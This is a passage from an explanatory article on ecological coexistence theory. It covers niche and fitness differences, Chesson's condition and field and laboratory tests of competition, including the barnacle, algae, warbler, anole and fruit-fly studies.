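| 95 | 1.05 | 67 | 55 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 81 | 31 |
| 65 | 1.54 | 95 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 100 | 0 |

Coexistence in this sense means only that a species does not disappear. With a carrying capacity of 65, species 2 persists with eight individuals, nearly nine-tenths fewer than it would have alone. It is severely displaced but not excluded, and a run of bad years could eliminate it.

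An ecologist can apply the condition without knowing α or *K*. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the overlap is the square root of the product of the two sensitivities, and the fitness ratio is the square root of their ratio. When the carrying capacities are 100 and 95, the sensitivities are 0.57 for species 1 and 0.63 for species 2. Their product is 0.36, and its square root is the original overlap of 0.6.

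Because ρ is an average, it can be low even when one species strongly affects the other. Suppose species 1 has a strong effect on species 2 (α₂₁ = 0.9), while species 2 has a weak effect on species 1 (α₁₂ = 0.1). The overlap is only 0.3, but even with equal carrying capacities the fitness ratio is 3, close to the limit of 3.33. If the carrying capacity of species 2 falls more than 10% below that of species 1, species 2 disappears.

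Equal fitness doesn't guarantee coexistence. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) point out that the competition coefficients still matter when the fitness ratio is 1. If ρ is also 1, neither species tends to recover after becoming rare, and births and deaths randomly change their proportions until one species dies out. If ρ is greater than 1, each species harms its rival more than itself. No fitness ratio then satisfies Chesson's condition, and a large enough head start can decide which species wins.

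Badali and Zilman calculated how long two evenly matched species last when births and deaths are random. With complete overlap, the average time until one disappears grows as a power of the carrying capacity, K. With no overlap, it grows exponentially, at roughly e^K/(2K). Two species that each have a carrying capacity of 50 and breed about once a year would last around 5 × 10¹⁹ years, so some other cause would eliminate them long before random births and deaths did. Any incomplete overlap adds some of this exponential growth, but very little when the overlap is nearly complete. A new species with a positive invasion growth rate may still fail to establish itself because its first few members die without breeding. Badali and Zilman found that the probability of a successful invasion falls steadily as overlap increases.

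### How a large advantage changes the answer

Chesson's condition replaces a fixed limit on overlap with one that depends on the size of the advantage. If the stronger species has a fitness advantage of *F*, the weaker one survives only when ρ is below 1/F. The bell-shaped curves of MacArthur and Levins translate that into a distance between two species:

| Fitness advantage of the stronger species | Overlap must be below | Distance between peaks must exceed |
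|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.4*w* |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7*w* |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.0*w* |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.3*w* |

As the stronger species' advantage grows, the amount of overlap the weaker species can survive falls towards zero. With a thousandfold advantage, almost any competition eliminates the weaker species. In the simplest case, such an advantage means that the habitat supports 1,000 times as many of the stronger species as of the weaker one. Each individual of the stronger species may have only a tiny effect on the weaker one, but together they use up its entire carrying capacity.

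A fitness advantage in this sense combines how well a species does in a habitat with how much it suffers from its rival, so it is not the same as size, intelligence or any other single ability. An animal ten times as strong as another may be no better at finding seeds, and a greater ability to use some resource matters to the weaker species only if that resource limits the weaker species.

The last column of the table may make escape look too easy. Coexisting with a rival that has a thousandfold advantage, rather than a tenfold one, takes less than twice the distance, because bell-shaped curves become very thin at the edges. Two species could then avoid nearly all competition in the model by specialising in different seeds, even if they still competed for water or nesting space. *Diversification under Global Competition* (2026) argues that where a community shares limiting resources, models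 should not allow competition to vanish as species diverge. One simple remedy is to keep a minimum level of competition at every distance. If that minimum were 0.01 in both directions, no amount of specialisation could protect a species from a rival with more than a hundredfold advantage.

### Niche and fitness differences are linked

Under Chesson's condition, very similar species can coexist if their fitness difference is small enough for a small niche difference to offset it. *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) shows why ecologists usually can't expect this outcome. The traits that determine what a species eats also determine how well it eats, so a change in one trait usually alters both niche overlap and the fitness difference.

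Suppose that seeds 5 millimetres across are the most common on an island and that larger and smaller ones become rarer along a bell-shaped curve with a width of 2 millimetres. Each finch has a curve 1 millimetre wide. The resident finch prefers seeds of 6 millimetres. A new species that prefers 5.8 millimetres would differ slightly from the resident, and it would also be slightly closer to the best food supply. The formulas of Song and colleagues give these results for that newcomer and for one that prefers 5 millimetres:

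| Newcomer's favourite seed | Overlap (ρ) | Newcomer's fitness advantage | Largest advantage that allows coexistence (1/ρ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 mm | 0.990 | 1.037 | 1.010 | Newcomer excludes resident |
| 5.0 mm | 0.779 | 1.105 | 1.284 | Both persist |

The more similar newcomer eliminates the resident despite having the smaller fitness advantage, because its niche difference of 1% is too small to offset an advantage of nearly 4%. The other newcomer is better adapted to the island's seeds, but the resident survives because the two species eat sufficiently different food. On these figures, a newcomer that prefers smaller seeds than the resident can coexist with it only if their preferred seed sizes differ by at least 0.57 millimetres.

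The reason is mathematical and applies to many other models. Overlap is greatest when two species are identical. If the overlap curve is smooth at that peak, the loss of overlap, or niche difference, is proportional to the square of a small distance between the species. The fitness difference is usually proportional to the distance itself. Shrinking the distance to a tenth therefore cuts the fitness difference to about a tenth but the niche difference to about a hundredth. Below some distance, the fitness difference exceeds the niche difference and the species can't coexist.

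Song and colleagues conclude that this restores limiting similarity in a modified form. Species can coexist if they are equivalent, in which case only chance separates them, or if they differ substantially, but not if they are very similar without being equivalent. The minimum difference varies from case to case, so the result doesn't bring back fixed limits such as 1.56*w* or a size ratio of 1.3. Even the modified rule disappears in the finch example if the resident already prefers the most common seeds. The rule also depends on a smooth overlap curve. Song and colleagues consider smoothness a biological requirement, but some of the models that allow tight packing use curves with a sharp peak. In small populations, random births and deaths can also overwhelm a slight advantage.

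The link also makes the outcome of competition harder to explain. Chesson had described niche overlap as independent of how well species are adapted to their environment, but in the finch example both depend on a preference for seeds of a certain size. Song and colleagues therefore treat niche and fitness differences as summaries of the outcome and look for its causes in the traits that produce those differences. If a finch species' beak changes and it begins to coexist with a rival, they would explain the coexistence by the beak and the available seeds, and use the increase in niche difference to describe it.

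### The measures can disagree

Researchers also haven't agreed on how to calculate the two quantities. Modern coexistence theory has a separate version for communities of many species, which adjusts each species' invasion growth rate for how strongly the species responds to competition, then averages the adjusted rates. This average is called stabilisation, and a species' fitness difference is the gap between its own adjusted rate and the average. Song and colleagues proved that these definitions can never match those of the two-species version, although ecologists use the same terms for both. For two species, both versions still give the same prediction of which species survive.

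The invasion test is less reliable with more than two species. Positive invasion growth rates are still evidence of coexistence, but they don't prove it, because a species may increase when it first arrives and then cause the loss of another species that it needs to persist. A group of species may also coexist stably even though one of them could not return to the community after being lost.

The choice of method can also change the explanation for why species coexist. *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* (2023) applied four methods to one simulated data set and one set of measurements from plants. The methods produced different values for niche and fitness differences. They also led to different conclusions about how resource supply affected those differences in the simulation and how plant traits affected them in the real data. *Linking modern coexistence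 theory and contemporary niche theory* (2017) found that, in a general model of consumers and resources, changing the ratio in which resources are supplied alters fitness differences, while changing how much the species' effects on those resources overlap alters niche differences. An ecologist using another method might divide the same changes differently between niche and fitness differences. Two studies that report niche differences of 0.4 are therefore comparable only if they calculated them in the same way.

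## How do species with similar needs live side by side?

Two species may have a niche difference of 0.4 because they eat different seeds, breed well in different years or suffer from different parasites, but the number alone does not identify the cause. Ecologists have proposed several mechanisms by which similar species coexist, many of them forms of niche partitioning, the division of resources, places or times among species that would otherwise compete.

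### Feeding in different parts of a tree

In the 1950s, MacArthur studied five species of wood warbler in the spruce woods of Maine and Vermont. All five are small birds of similar shape that eat mainly insects in summer, and some ornithologists thought they occupied the same niche. MacArthur wanted to know what was "preventing all but one from being exterminated by competition" (quoted in *Population Ecology of Some Warblers of Northeastern Coniferous Forests*, Ecological Society of America, 2016).

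MacArthur divided the trees into 16 zones by height and distance from the trunk, and recorded where each bird fed. According to Stanford University's *MacArthur's Warblers*, Cape May warblers fed mostly on the outside near the top, and bay-breasted warblers in the interior at middle height. Cape May warblers also often caught insects in flight, while bay-breasted warblers searched slowly and so probably found more caterpillars. The species nested at somewhat different times, which staggered their peak demand for food.

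According to Sherry and Kent (2022), in *Extensions and limitations of MacArthur (1958)*, MacArthur argued that warblers' different ways of feeding exposed them to different insects, which weakened competition without ending it. He acknowledged that the birds had "certain foods in common". Textbooks usually print a picture of a tree with each warbler in its own zone, but Sherry and Kent object that MacArthur never claimed the birds simply divided up the tree.

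Researchers have since tested that argument with methods MacArthur lacked. Penn State's *Foraging on the wing* (2025) describes a study of 13 warbler species in northeastern New York. The team watched the birds feed over 20 years and used DNA from droppings, collected over five summers, to identify the insects they had eaten. The species differed strongly in where and how they fed, as MacArthur had found, but only slightly in what they ate. More than 75% of the samples contained the same snipefly, the most common insect in the area.

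The evidence that warblers divide the trees is therefore stronger than the evidence that they divide the food. When two warblers eat the same kind of fly, feeding at different heights reduces competition only if the flies that one bird eats would not have reached the other. Snipeflies may also have been too plentiful to be a limiting resource. Sherry and Kent think warblers coexist mainly by specialising in different places to search, while still competing for much of the same food, particularly in winter.

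Other insect-eaters divide their food more sharply. Bullington, Seidensticker and colleagues (2021), in *Do the evolutionary interactions between moths and bats promote niche partitioning*, found diet overlaps of only 2% to 22% among seven species of birds and bats that hunt at night. Bats find insects by listening for the echoes of their own ultrasonic calls, but some moths can hear those calls. The birds ate more of these moths than the bats did, probably because the moths can avoid a bat they hear.

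### Running short of different nutrients

In *Resource Competition between Plankton Algae*, Tilman (1977) used 76 long-term experiments to test whether two freshwater algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, could coexist on two limiting resources. Both species need phosphate, as well as silicate for their glassy cell walls. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate did. Both persisted when silicate limited *Asterionella* and phosphate limited *Cyclotella*.

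An invented example shows why. Suppose that *Asterionella* has an R* of 1 for phosphate and 4 for silicate, while *Cyclotella* has an R* of 3 for phosphate and 2 for silicate. For each unit of phosphate, *Asterionella* takes up three units of silicate and *Cyclotella* takes up one. The water supplies 13 units of phosphate and a varying amount of silicate. Each species, grown alone, multiplies until one of the nutrients falls to its R*:

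| Silicate supplied | Left by *Asterionella* alone | Left by *Cyclotella* alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Phosphate 11, silicate 4 | Phosphate 5, silicate 2 | *Cyclotella* excludes *Asterionella* |
| 24 | Phosphate 6.3, silicate 4 | Phosphate 3, silicate 14 | Both persist |
| 44 | Phosphate 1, silicate 8 | Phosphate 3, silicate 34 | *Asterionella* excludes *Cyclotella* |

With 24 units of silicate, *Asterionella* runs short of silicate and *Cyclotella* runs short of phosphate. Each leaves plenty of the nutrient that limits the other, so each can invade the other. The same is true for any silicate supply between 14 and 34 units. Coexistence also requires each species to take up relatively more of the nutrient that limits it, so that it limits its own growth more than its rival's. If the two species swapped uptake ratios, whichever established first would exclude the other at 24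 units.

Tilman's model also worked outside the laboratory, explaining almost 75% of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient of silicate and phosphate in Lake Michigan.

### Good years and bad years

According to Sommer (1994), competition theory allows only as many species to coexist in steady conditions as there are resources limiting their growth. Yet a lake can contain dozens of species of algae that need much the same nutrients. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, found this especially puzzling because nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition should be severe, and turbulent open water offers few separate places to live. Different colours of light may count as separate resources, since Burson and colleagues (2019) found that algae limited by a single nutrient could coexist by using different colours.

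Hutchinson's main explanation was that conditions change before one species can exclude another. He compared the time that exclusion takes with the time between significant seasonal changes. Laboratory animals in constant conditions, and perhaps some bacteria, can finish competing before anything changes. Birds and mammals live through many seasons, so exclusion can still happen, but the winner must cope with the full range of conditions. Algae breed at an intermediate speed, so one species may be gaining on another when the season changes and the advantage passes to its rival.

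He also recognized that if populations merely rose and fell with the weather, some should eventually die out by chance. Yet sediments from Linsley Pond in Connecticut show that several species of algae lived there together over long periods. Lasting coexistence requires something that helps each species recover when it becomes rare.

Chesson and the biologist Robert Warner found such a mechanism in 1981, using a model of reef fish in which adults hold territories. When an adult dies, a young fish takes its place, and each species' chance of filling the vacancy depends on how many young it has produced. Let *d* be the fraction of adults that die each year, and let *B* be the number of young per adult. A rare species then multiplies each year by:

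(1 − d) + d × (B of the rare species ÷ B of the common species)

Suppose the weaker species produces three times as many young per adult as the stronger one in odd years, and the stronger species produces four times as many as the weaker one in even years. Over two years, each species when rare multiplies by these amounts:

| Adults that die each year | Weaker species | Stronger species |
|---|---|---|
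| 100% | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.33 × 4 = 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.2 × 0.925 = 1.11 | 0.933 × 1.3 = 1.21 |

If every adult dies each year, the weaker species loses a quarter of its numbers every two years and eventually disappears, even though conditions keep changing. If only a tenth of adults die each year, the weaker species grows by 11% every two years, and either species can increase when rare. In *Coexistence mediated by recruitment fluctuations*, Warner and Chesson describe the gains from good years as stored in the adult population, a mechanism called the storage effect.

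According to the University of Arizona's account, the storage effect has three requirements: species respond differently to the environment, each faces more competition when conditions suit it, and competition does less harm when conditions are poor. In the fish example, a common species has many young in its good years, and they compete mainly with each other for the few vacancies. A rare species has its good years when its rival has few young. Surviving adults are only one way to meet the third requirement, and *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) treats the storage effect as a general phenomenon that can arise in many ways.

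### Reaching empty ground first

A poorer competitor can also survive by spreading quickly to places that the better one has not reached. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, use a model of this kind, in which each site has room for one plant. For two species, the equations are:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

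Here *p* is the fraction of sites that a species occupies, *c* is the rate at which it colonises new ones, and *m* is the death rate. Species 1 is the better competitor and takes over any site it reaches, even if species 2 already lives there. Species 2 can settle only on empty sites. The last term is the rate at which species 2 loses sites to species 1.

Setting the first equation to zero shows that species 1 fills a fraction 1 − m/c₁ of the sites. Some always remain empty, because plants die and species 1 needs time to reach the gaps. Putting that fraction into the second equation gives the condition for species 2 to increase when it is rare:

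c₂ > c₁²/m

If the death rate is 0.05 and species 1 has a colonisation rate of 0.1, species 1 fills half the sites. Species 2 needs a colonisation rate above 0.2 to persist. At 0.4, it occupies a quarter of the sites, although it loses every direct contest. At 0.15, it disappears even though it colonises faster than species 1, because it cannot reach new sites quickly enough to replace those it loses.

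### Enemies of the common species

A predator or parasite can maintain coexistence if it does most harm to whichever species is common. In the earlier example of complete overlap, species 1, with a carrying capacity of 100, excludes species 2, with a carrying capacity of 95. Suppose each species has its own parasite, which spreads more easily as its host becomes common, so that each individual in the equations limits its own species 1.1 times as much as before, while its effect on the other species stays the same.

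Alone, species 1 now levels off at about 91 and species 2 at about 86, each low enough for the other species to grow. Together, species 1 settles at about 71 and species 2 at about 21. If a parasite harmed both species equally, species 1 would keep its advantage and still exclude species 2.

Hutchinson reported that he and MacArthur had found a similar result for predators. Two competing prey species may sometimes coexist if a predator limits only one of them, or if different predators limit the two species. But an enemy can favour the stronger competitor. Catford and colleagues describe white-tailed deer in the United States that prefer to eat native plants and so help three introduced species that grow among those plants.

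### Evolving apart

Competing species can evolve to become less alike, a process the biologists William Brown and Edward O. Wilson named character displacement in 1956. Where two closely related species meet, the individuals that compete least with the other species tend to leave more offspring. *An invasive species drives rapid evolution in a native* (2014) explains that the two species can then coexist if they diverge enough to divide their resources.

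*Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener* (Stuart, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of the idea on lizards in Florida. The green anole, *Anolis carolinensis*, was the only anole native to the southeastern United States until the brown anole, *Anolis sagrei*, arrived from Cuba. A green anole without close competitors uses a tree from the ground to the crown. In May 1995, the researchers released brown anoles on three small islands where green anoles lived, and left three similar islands alone. By August, the green anoles on the islands with brown anoles were perching higher than those on the other three.

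In 2010, the team compared six islands that brown anoles had colonised since 1994 with five that they had not. Green anoles on the colonised islands had larger toepads with more lamellae, the sticky scales that help a lizard hold on to narrow, smooth branches. Over about 20 generations, the two groups had diverged by roughly 1.8 standard deviations in toepad area (0.091 per generation) and 1.5 in the number of lamellae (0.077 per generation).

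The researchers also tested other explanations. Climbing might enlarge a growing lizard's toepads without any evolution, so they collected eggs laid by females from eight islands and raised the young in identical conditions. The difference in toepad size persisted, which suggests it was genetic, though they could not rule out effects passed on in other ways. DNA from 379 lizards showed no sign that large-toed animals had spread from one colonised island to another. Vegetation did not differ between the two groups of islands in ways that would affect climbing.

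This is strong evidence that the brown anoles caused the change, but how they caused it is less clear. The species probably compete for space and may compete for food, but anoles of one species may also eat those of the other. The green anoles also lost habitat when they moved out of the lower parts of the trees. Stuart and colleagues left open how far evolution can offset the harm from an invasion.

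Evolution can push competitors together as well as apart. In *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, Pastore, Barabás and colleagues (2021) modelled two species under two pressures, one towards the trait best suited to the environment and one away from their competitor. The species could diverge without losing much growth in a broad environment, but in a narrow one they often converged on the same best trait, and one excluded the other. Pastore and colleagues concluded that evolution often destroys coexistence and noted that few examples of character displacement are unequivocal.

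### What happens when a species escapes its trade-off?

Most of these mechanisms depend on a trade-off, in which being better at one thing makes an organism worse at another. *Asterionella* can live on less phosphate than *Cyclotella* but needs more silicate. The fish that breeds better in odd years breeds worse in even ones, and the plant that always outcompetes others for a site is slow to reach new ones. Among warblers, smaller birds hover more and longer-legged birds tend to feed near the ground, which suggests that no single build suits every way of hunting. Enemies fit the pattern less well because the limit on the common species comes from another organism rather than from its own body, so a species that moves to a new continent may escape that limit.

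According to the universal trade-off hypothesis, similar species everywhere face the same constraints, so a newcomer should be able to coexist with the resident species. Catford and colleagues accept this explanation for why few species, if any, died out through competition after the great migrations in the fossil record. They argue that people can now free some species from these constraints in two ways. Farmers and gardeners sow certain plants repeatedly over large areas, so a plant that spreads slowly no longer depends on its own seeds. Importers also bring in plants without their pests and diseases. On average, European plants growing wild in the United States have 84% fewer kinds of fungal disease than they do in Europe.

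The two-species example shows how either change can cause exclusion. Suppose species 1, the slow coloniser, grows in nearby gardens, and its seeds arrive from them fast enough to colonise 5% of the sites in an empty plot per unit of time. Its share of the sites rises from 50% to 71%. Species 2 then finds fewer empty sites and loses more of those it has, so it disappears. The same happens if species 1 loses its enemies and its death rate halves. In both cases, species 1 overcomes the slow spread or high death rate that had left room for species 2, without becoming better at winning a site.

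Catford and colleagues ran the same test on 250 simulated communities of 20 species. They had generated 500 million communities at random, always giving better competitors lower colonisation rates, and only these 250 could persist. The trade-off therefore allows coexistence only if the species are also suitably spaced along it. In each community, they then chose one species as the "invader" and freed it from the trade-off by giving it either a supply of seeds from outside or a lower death rate. Because the invader had been coexisting with the other 19 species, any extinctions resulted from this change.

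In one community, the invader ranked tenth as a competitor. A small supply of outside seeds eliminated three of the ten species ranked below it, doubling the supply eliminated five, and quadrupling it eliminated seven. The species with colonisation rates closest to the invader's suffered first. The nine better competitors were unaffected because they could still take any site from it. Partitioning thus protects a weaker species only while something constrains the stronger one.

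The simulations show how such extinctions could happen, but they don't measure how often they do. They assume that a better competitor always takes over an occupied site at once, and that all the species grow at the same times and in the same places. Catford and colleagues also stress that most introduced species never become dominant, and that many fail to establish themselves outside the places where people grow them. But the researchers expect these extinctions to take tens to hundreds of generations, so a native plant could remain common for decades after the arrival of the species that will eventually eliminate it.

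## How well does the theory predict who survives?

Exclusion is often too slow to observe in the wild, but barnacles make it easier to study. They can't move once they attach to a rock, so a researcher can follow each one until it dies. In 1954, Joseph Connell, an American ecologist working in Scotland, began using them to test whether competition kept a species out of places where it could otherwise live. He published the results in 1961.

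### Two barnacles on a Scottish shore

According to Macmillan's *Competition can affect species' distributions*, adults of the small barnacle *Chthamalus stellatus* live near the top of the tidal zone on Scotland's rocky shores, and adult *Balanus balanoides* live lower down, with little overlap. Young *Chthamalus* also settle on the lower shore, but few survive there. Connell could not tell from this pattern alone whether the lower shore was unsuitable for them or *Balanus* was killing them.

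*The Influence of Interspecific Competition and Other Factors* describes how Connell tested whether the barnacle *Balanus* displaces another barnacle, *Chthamalus*. He laid glass plates over patches of rock and marked the position of every *Chthamalus* in ink. He also took stones carrying *Chthamalus* from the high shore and screwed them to the rock further down. After young *Balanus* had settled in spring, at densities of up to 49 per square centimetre, he divided each mapped patch in two and tossed a coin to decide which half to clear. On that half, he used a needle to remove every *Balanus* touching or surrounding a *Chthamalus*. He left the other half alone and counted the surviving *Chthamalus* on both halves every four to six weeks for a year.

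*Chthamalus* survived better without *Balanus* in 14 of the 16 areas. One exception was high on the shore, where adults of the two species normally mix, and the other was a stone on which a starfish ate the barnacles. Connell later explained that *Balanus* grew faster and smothered, crushed or undercut *Chthamalus*. Within two months, *Balanus* had wholly or partly covered about a fifth of the *Chthamalus* on undisturbed rock. *Chthamalus* seldom crowded each other, and in the areas that Connell had cleared of *Balanus*, such crowding caused only 6 of 167 deaths.

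After a year, however, the relative numbers of the two species had barely changed. *Balanus* died at about the same rate as *Chthamalus*, mostly from crowding by other *Balanus*. It was taking up more space by growing larger, while some of the surviving *Chthamalus* were only a third of their normal volume and probably produced fewer larvae. Older *Chthamalus* also died in large numbers beside *Balanus*, which suggested that few of the first year's survivors would last through a second. Someone who counted barnacles only at the start and end of the year could have missed the exclusion.

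*Chthamalus* has a refuge at the top of the shore because it tolerates heat and drying better than *Balanus*. During a warm, calm spell in spring 1955, the sea did not reach the highest area for days. Between February and May, 92% of the one-year-old *Balanus* there died, compared with 62% of the seven-month-old *Chthamalus*. In a later experiment, an opaque roof over part of the high shore kept *Balanus* alive through the summer, and it overgrew *Chthamalus* there too. The stronger competitor on this shore therefore wins wherever it can survive, as Hutchinson's account of the niche would predict. A predatory snail also killed *Chthamalus* on the middle and lower shore, where cages that kept the snail out greatly improved survival for about eight months.

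### How often do field experiments detect competition?

In 1983, Connell and another American ecologist, Thomas Schoener, separately reviewed the field experiments on competition between species. Their figures look very different:

| | Connell | Schoener |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed | 72 | 164 |
| Studies that detected competition | Most | About 90% |
| Species affected | Just over half | 76% |
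| Individual experiments that detected competition | About 40% | Not his main measure |

Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Schoener's 76% includes every species that competition affected at least some of the time. Competition affected 57% of species under all the conditions tested, which is close to Connell's figure for species. Connell's 40% is the share of individual experiments that found competition, so a bird that competes for seeds in one dry year but not in three wet ones would add one positive result out of four. Both figures may also be too high for nature as a whole, because ecologists tend to run these experiments on species they already suspect of competing.

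Detecting competition is also much easier than testing whether it decides which species survive. A plant that grows 10% less beside a rival is competing with it, but may not be at risk of exclusion. *Patterns of consequences of interspecific competition in natural communities*, a 1992 review, found 101 field experiments on plants, but 63% tested only whether competition affected one species at a single time and place. The few experiments that measured broader effects always found significant ones: five on where species lived, two on their relative abundance and four on diversity.

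### Do plants suffer more from their own kind?

Species are more likely to coexist if each limits itself more than it limits its rivals, so ecologists have tried to compare the two effects. The 1992 review found only seven suitable experiments, in which competition within species was not usually stronger than competition between them. In 2018, Peter Adler, an ecologist at Utah State University, and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a larger set of plant studies. Where both kinds of neighbour harmed a plant, those of its own species did four to five times as much harm on average as those of other species.

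Shinohara and Ohsaki (2025), in *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance*, collected 89 observations from 12 experiments in which researchers grew the same species both in clumps of their own kind and randomly mixed with others. If a plant's own kind were its worst competitors, it should have grown less well in clumps. Plants grew better in clumps in 53 of the 89 cases. They did about 12% better in clumps on average, but the average difference could have been due to chance.

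Height explained part of the variation. Plants shorter than their competitors tended to do better in clumps, where taller species were less likely to shade them, while taller plants did better in mixtures. The experiments mostly used fertile, well-watered plots, which may have made light the main limiting resource and hidden differences in how species obtain water or nutrients. They also usually measured growth rather than whether a population would persist.

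The 2018 meta-analysis gave every estimate equal weight, however uncertain. Shinohara and Ohsaki also note that the gap between competition within a species and competition between species was smaller in controlled experiments and greenhouses than in observations and field studies. Errors in field data could produce this pattern, because models can overestimate competition within a species and underestimate competition between species when ecologists measure the density of neighbouring plants inaccurately. The true ratio is therefore probably lower than four or five, although neither study establishes what it is.

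A plant species can also persist when each neighbour of a rival species harms it more than each neighbour of its own. Suppose a field can support 200 short plants or 100 tall ones. Each tall plant harms the short species as much as 1.5 short plants do, and each short plant harms the tall species 0.4 times as much as a tall plant does. A field full of tall plants takes up the equivalent of 150 places for short plants, so 50 remain. A field full of short plants takes up the equivalent of 80 places for tall ones, so 20 remain. Each species can therefore invade a field full of the other, and both persist. Experiments that compare only the effects of individual neighbours leave out how many plants of each species the habitat can support, which the prediction also depends on.

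### Niche differences in 953 pairs of species

Chesson's condition includes both halves by comparing niche and fitness differences. Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, asked which of the two does more to separate pairs that should coexist from pairs that should not. They recalculated both in the same way for 953 pairs of species, including algae, bacteria, yeast, and annual and perennial plants. On their scale, a species should persist if its niche difference exceeds its fitness difference:

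| | Median niche difference | Median fitness difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that should coexist | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Other pairs | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The two groups had similar fitness differences but different niche differences. Nearly 80% of the pairs fell into two clusters, one with niche differences near 0 and the other near 1. In the first cluster, even a small fitness disadvantage leads to exclusion, while in the second a species can persist despite a large one. Fitness differences matter most between these extremes, where there were few pairs. The clusters did not correspond to particular kinds of organism or experiment, and Buche and colleagues could not say what caused them.

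As the word "predicted" in their title indicates, they calculated whether each pair should coexist rather than observing whether it did. The calculation used the same niche and fitness differences that they then compared, usually estimated from short experiments. The comparison shows which part of the formula varies most between the two groups, but not whether the formula is right. Testing that would require checking whether the species expected to disappear actually did.

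Species that already live together provide a rough test of the theory. In *Bringing the Mechanistic Approach Back to Life*, Hawlena and colleagues (2022) searched for experiments that tested whether each species could increase when rare, and found only 24 adequate studies, mostly of plants and algae. Only 37% of the species combinations found together in nature passed the test. Hawlena and colleagues suggest that the other 63% may be on their way to exclusion, but the experiments may instead have left out whatever keeps the species together. Most of the experiments that introduced a rare species were short, and 88% of the 24 studies included only two species at a time, so they could easily have missed the benefit of a predator or an occasional good year.

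The same review found that support varied with the mechanism tested. Experiments supported coexistence through different limiting resources in 81% of 47 combinations of species, through the storage effect in 74% of 19, and through specialised enemies, such as a parasite that attacks mainly one species, in 46% of 164. The tests of resources mostly used algae and those of the storage effect mostly used land plants, so the percentages may partly reflect which organisms ecologists chose to study.

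### What 84 studies have established

In *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) reviewed how ecologists have applied Chesson's framework to real communities. They screened 1,230 publications and found 84 that met their criteria. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, and 24 tried to identify the mechanisms that let species coexist.

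To measure a mechanism, researchers fit a model to a community, calculate a rare species' growth rate, and repeat the calculation with that mechanism switched off. For instance, they might remove the link between good years and crowding on which the storage effect depends. If the growth rate falls, the mechanism was helping the species persist. The studies reported growth rates in different units, so Adler and colleagues compared only whether each effect was positive or negative:

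| Mechanism | Share of effects that were positive | 95% confidence interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage effect over time | 69% | 49–84% | 94 |
| Mechanisms that do not need a varying environment | 79% | 62–90% | 62 |
| Different responses to fluctuating competition | 49% | 33–65% | 35 |

A mechanism with no real effect would appear positive about half the time by chance. The second row, at 79%, is clearly above that level. It covers everything that could help species coexist under constant conditions, including dividing resources and having different enemies. The storage effect is less certain, because its 94 observations come from only eight studies and its interval just includes 50%, but Adler and colleagues consider the evidence for it solid. In 11 cases it was large enough to determine whether a species could increase when rare, and it helped in nine of them. The third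 mechanism, which depends on some species coping better than others with an unsteady supply of resources, was as likely to hurt as to help.

Ecologists have studied so few mechanisms, in so few places, that the review can't establish which matter most in nature. Of the 84 studies, 41 took place in grassland or used herbaceous plants, and 33 of those involved annual plants, mainly from California, Spain and Australia. Only three examined the storage effect across space. None measured how much each species' numbers build up in the places that suit it best, a process that Adler and colleagues suspect may be the strongest mechanism in many communities.

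A family tree is a poor guide to which species can share a habitat. Charles Darwin proposed that the distance between species on the tree would predict how much their niches differ. However, many of the 13 studies of niche and fitness differences that examined evolution or relatedness found that this distance was more closely linked to fitness differences than to niche differences. Distant relatives may therefore differ more in competitive strength without differing as much in their needs. Shinohara and Ohsaki likewise found that relatedness did not predict how plants responded to growing among their own kind, although their data included few close relatives.

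Eight studies looked at how plants change the soil, for example by building up microbes that harm their own seedlings. These changes created niche differences, as ecologists had expected, but they often favoured one plant so strongly that the fitness difference outweighed the niche difference and led to exclusion. Results for water were less consistent. In nine studies, the effects of changing the amount of water varied widely between pairs of plants, even within the same study.

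Of the 64 studies in Adler and colleagues' review that fitted a new model, only six tested it on independent data. Nine tested it on the data used to build it, and 49 did not test it. These models have to estimate what would happen if a species became rare or stopped having good years, which the researchers may never have observed. Adler and colleagues, who included many of their own papers in the review, wrote that "we simply do not know how much faith to put" in the models' numbers.

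They also describe a mistake from their own earlier work, in which Chu and Adler left yearly changes in competition out of a model because a standard statistical test favoured the simpler version. They later realised that the storage effect could not occur without those changes, so the model would have shown no such effect even if the plants had had one.

### Can the theory say when a species will disappear?

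Terry (2025), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, tested a forecast directly with fruit flies, which breed quickly enough for a species to disappear within months. *Drosophila pallidifrons* comes from cool highlands in Australia, and *Drosophila pandora* from warmer lowlands nearby. Terry started 240 populations of the highland species in small vials, each with three females and two males. Every 12 days, Terry moved the newly emerged flies to a fresh vial to found the next generation.

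The temperature began at 24°C and rose by 0.4°C each generation. In half of the vials the rise was steady, and in the other half Terry added random swings of 1.5°C. He also introduced the lowland species to half of the vials in each group. He then fitted a model to counts of more than 58,000 flies and used Chesson's condition to calculate the temperature at which the highland species could no longer persist with its competitor. For comparison, he used the same model to simulate each population generation by generation. The average generation in which the highland species disappeared was:

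| Temperature | Competitor present? | Observed | Coexistence theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Yes | 6.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Variable rise | Yes | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Steady rise | No | 7.6 | – | 6.3 |
| Variable rise | No | 5.6 | – | 5.7 |

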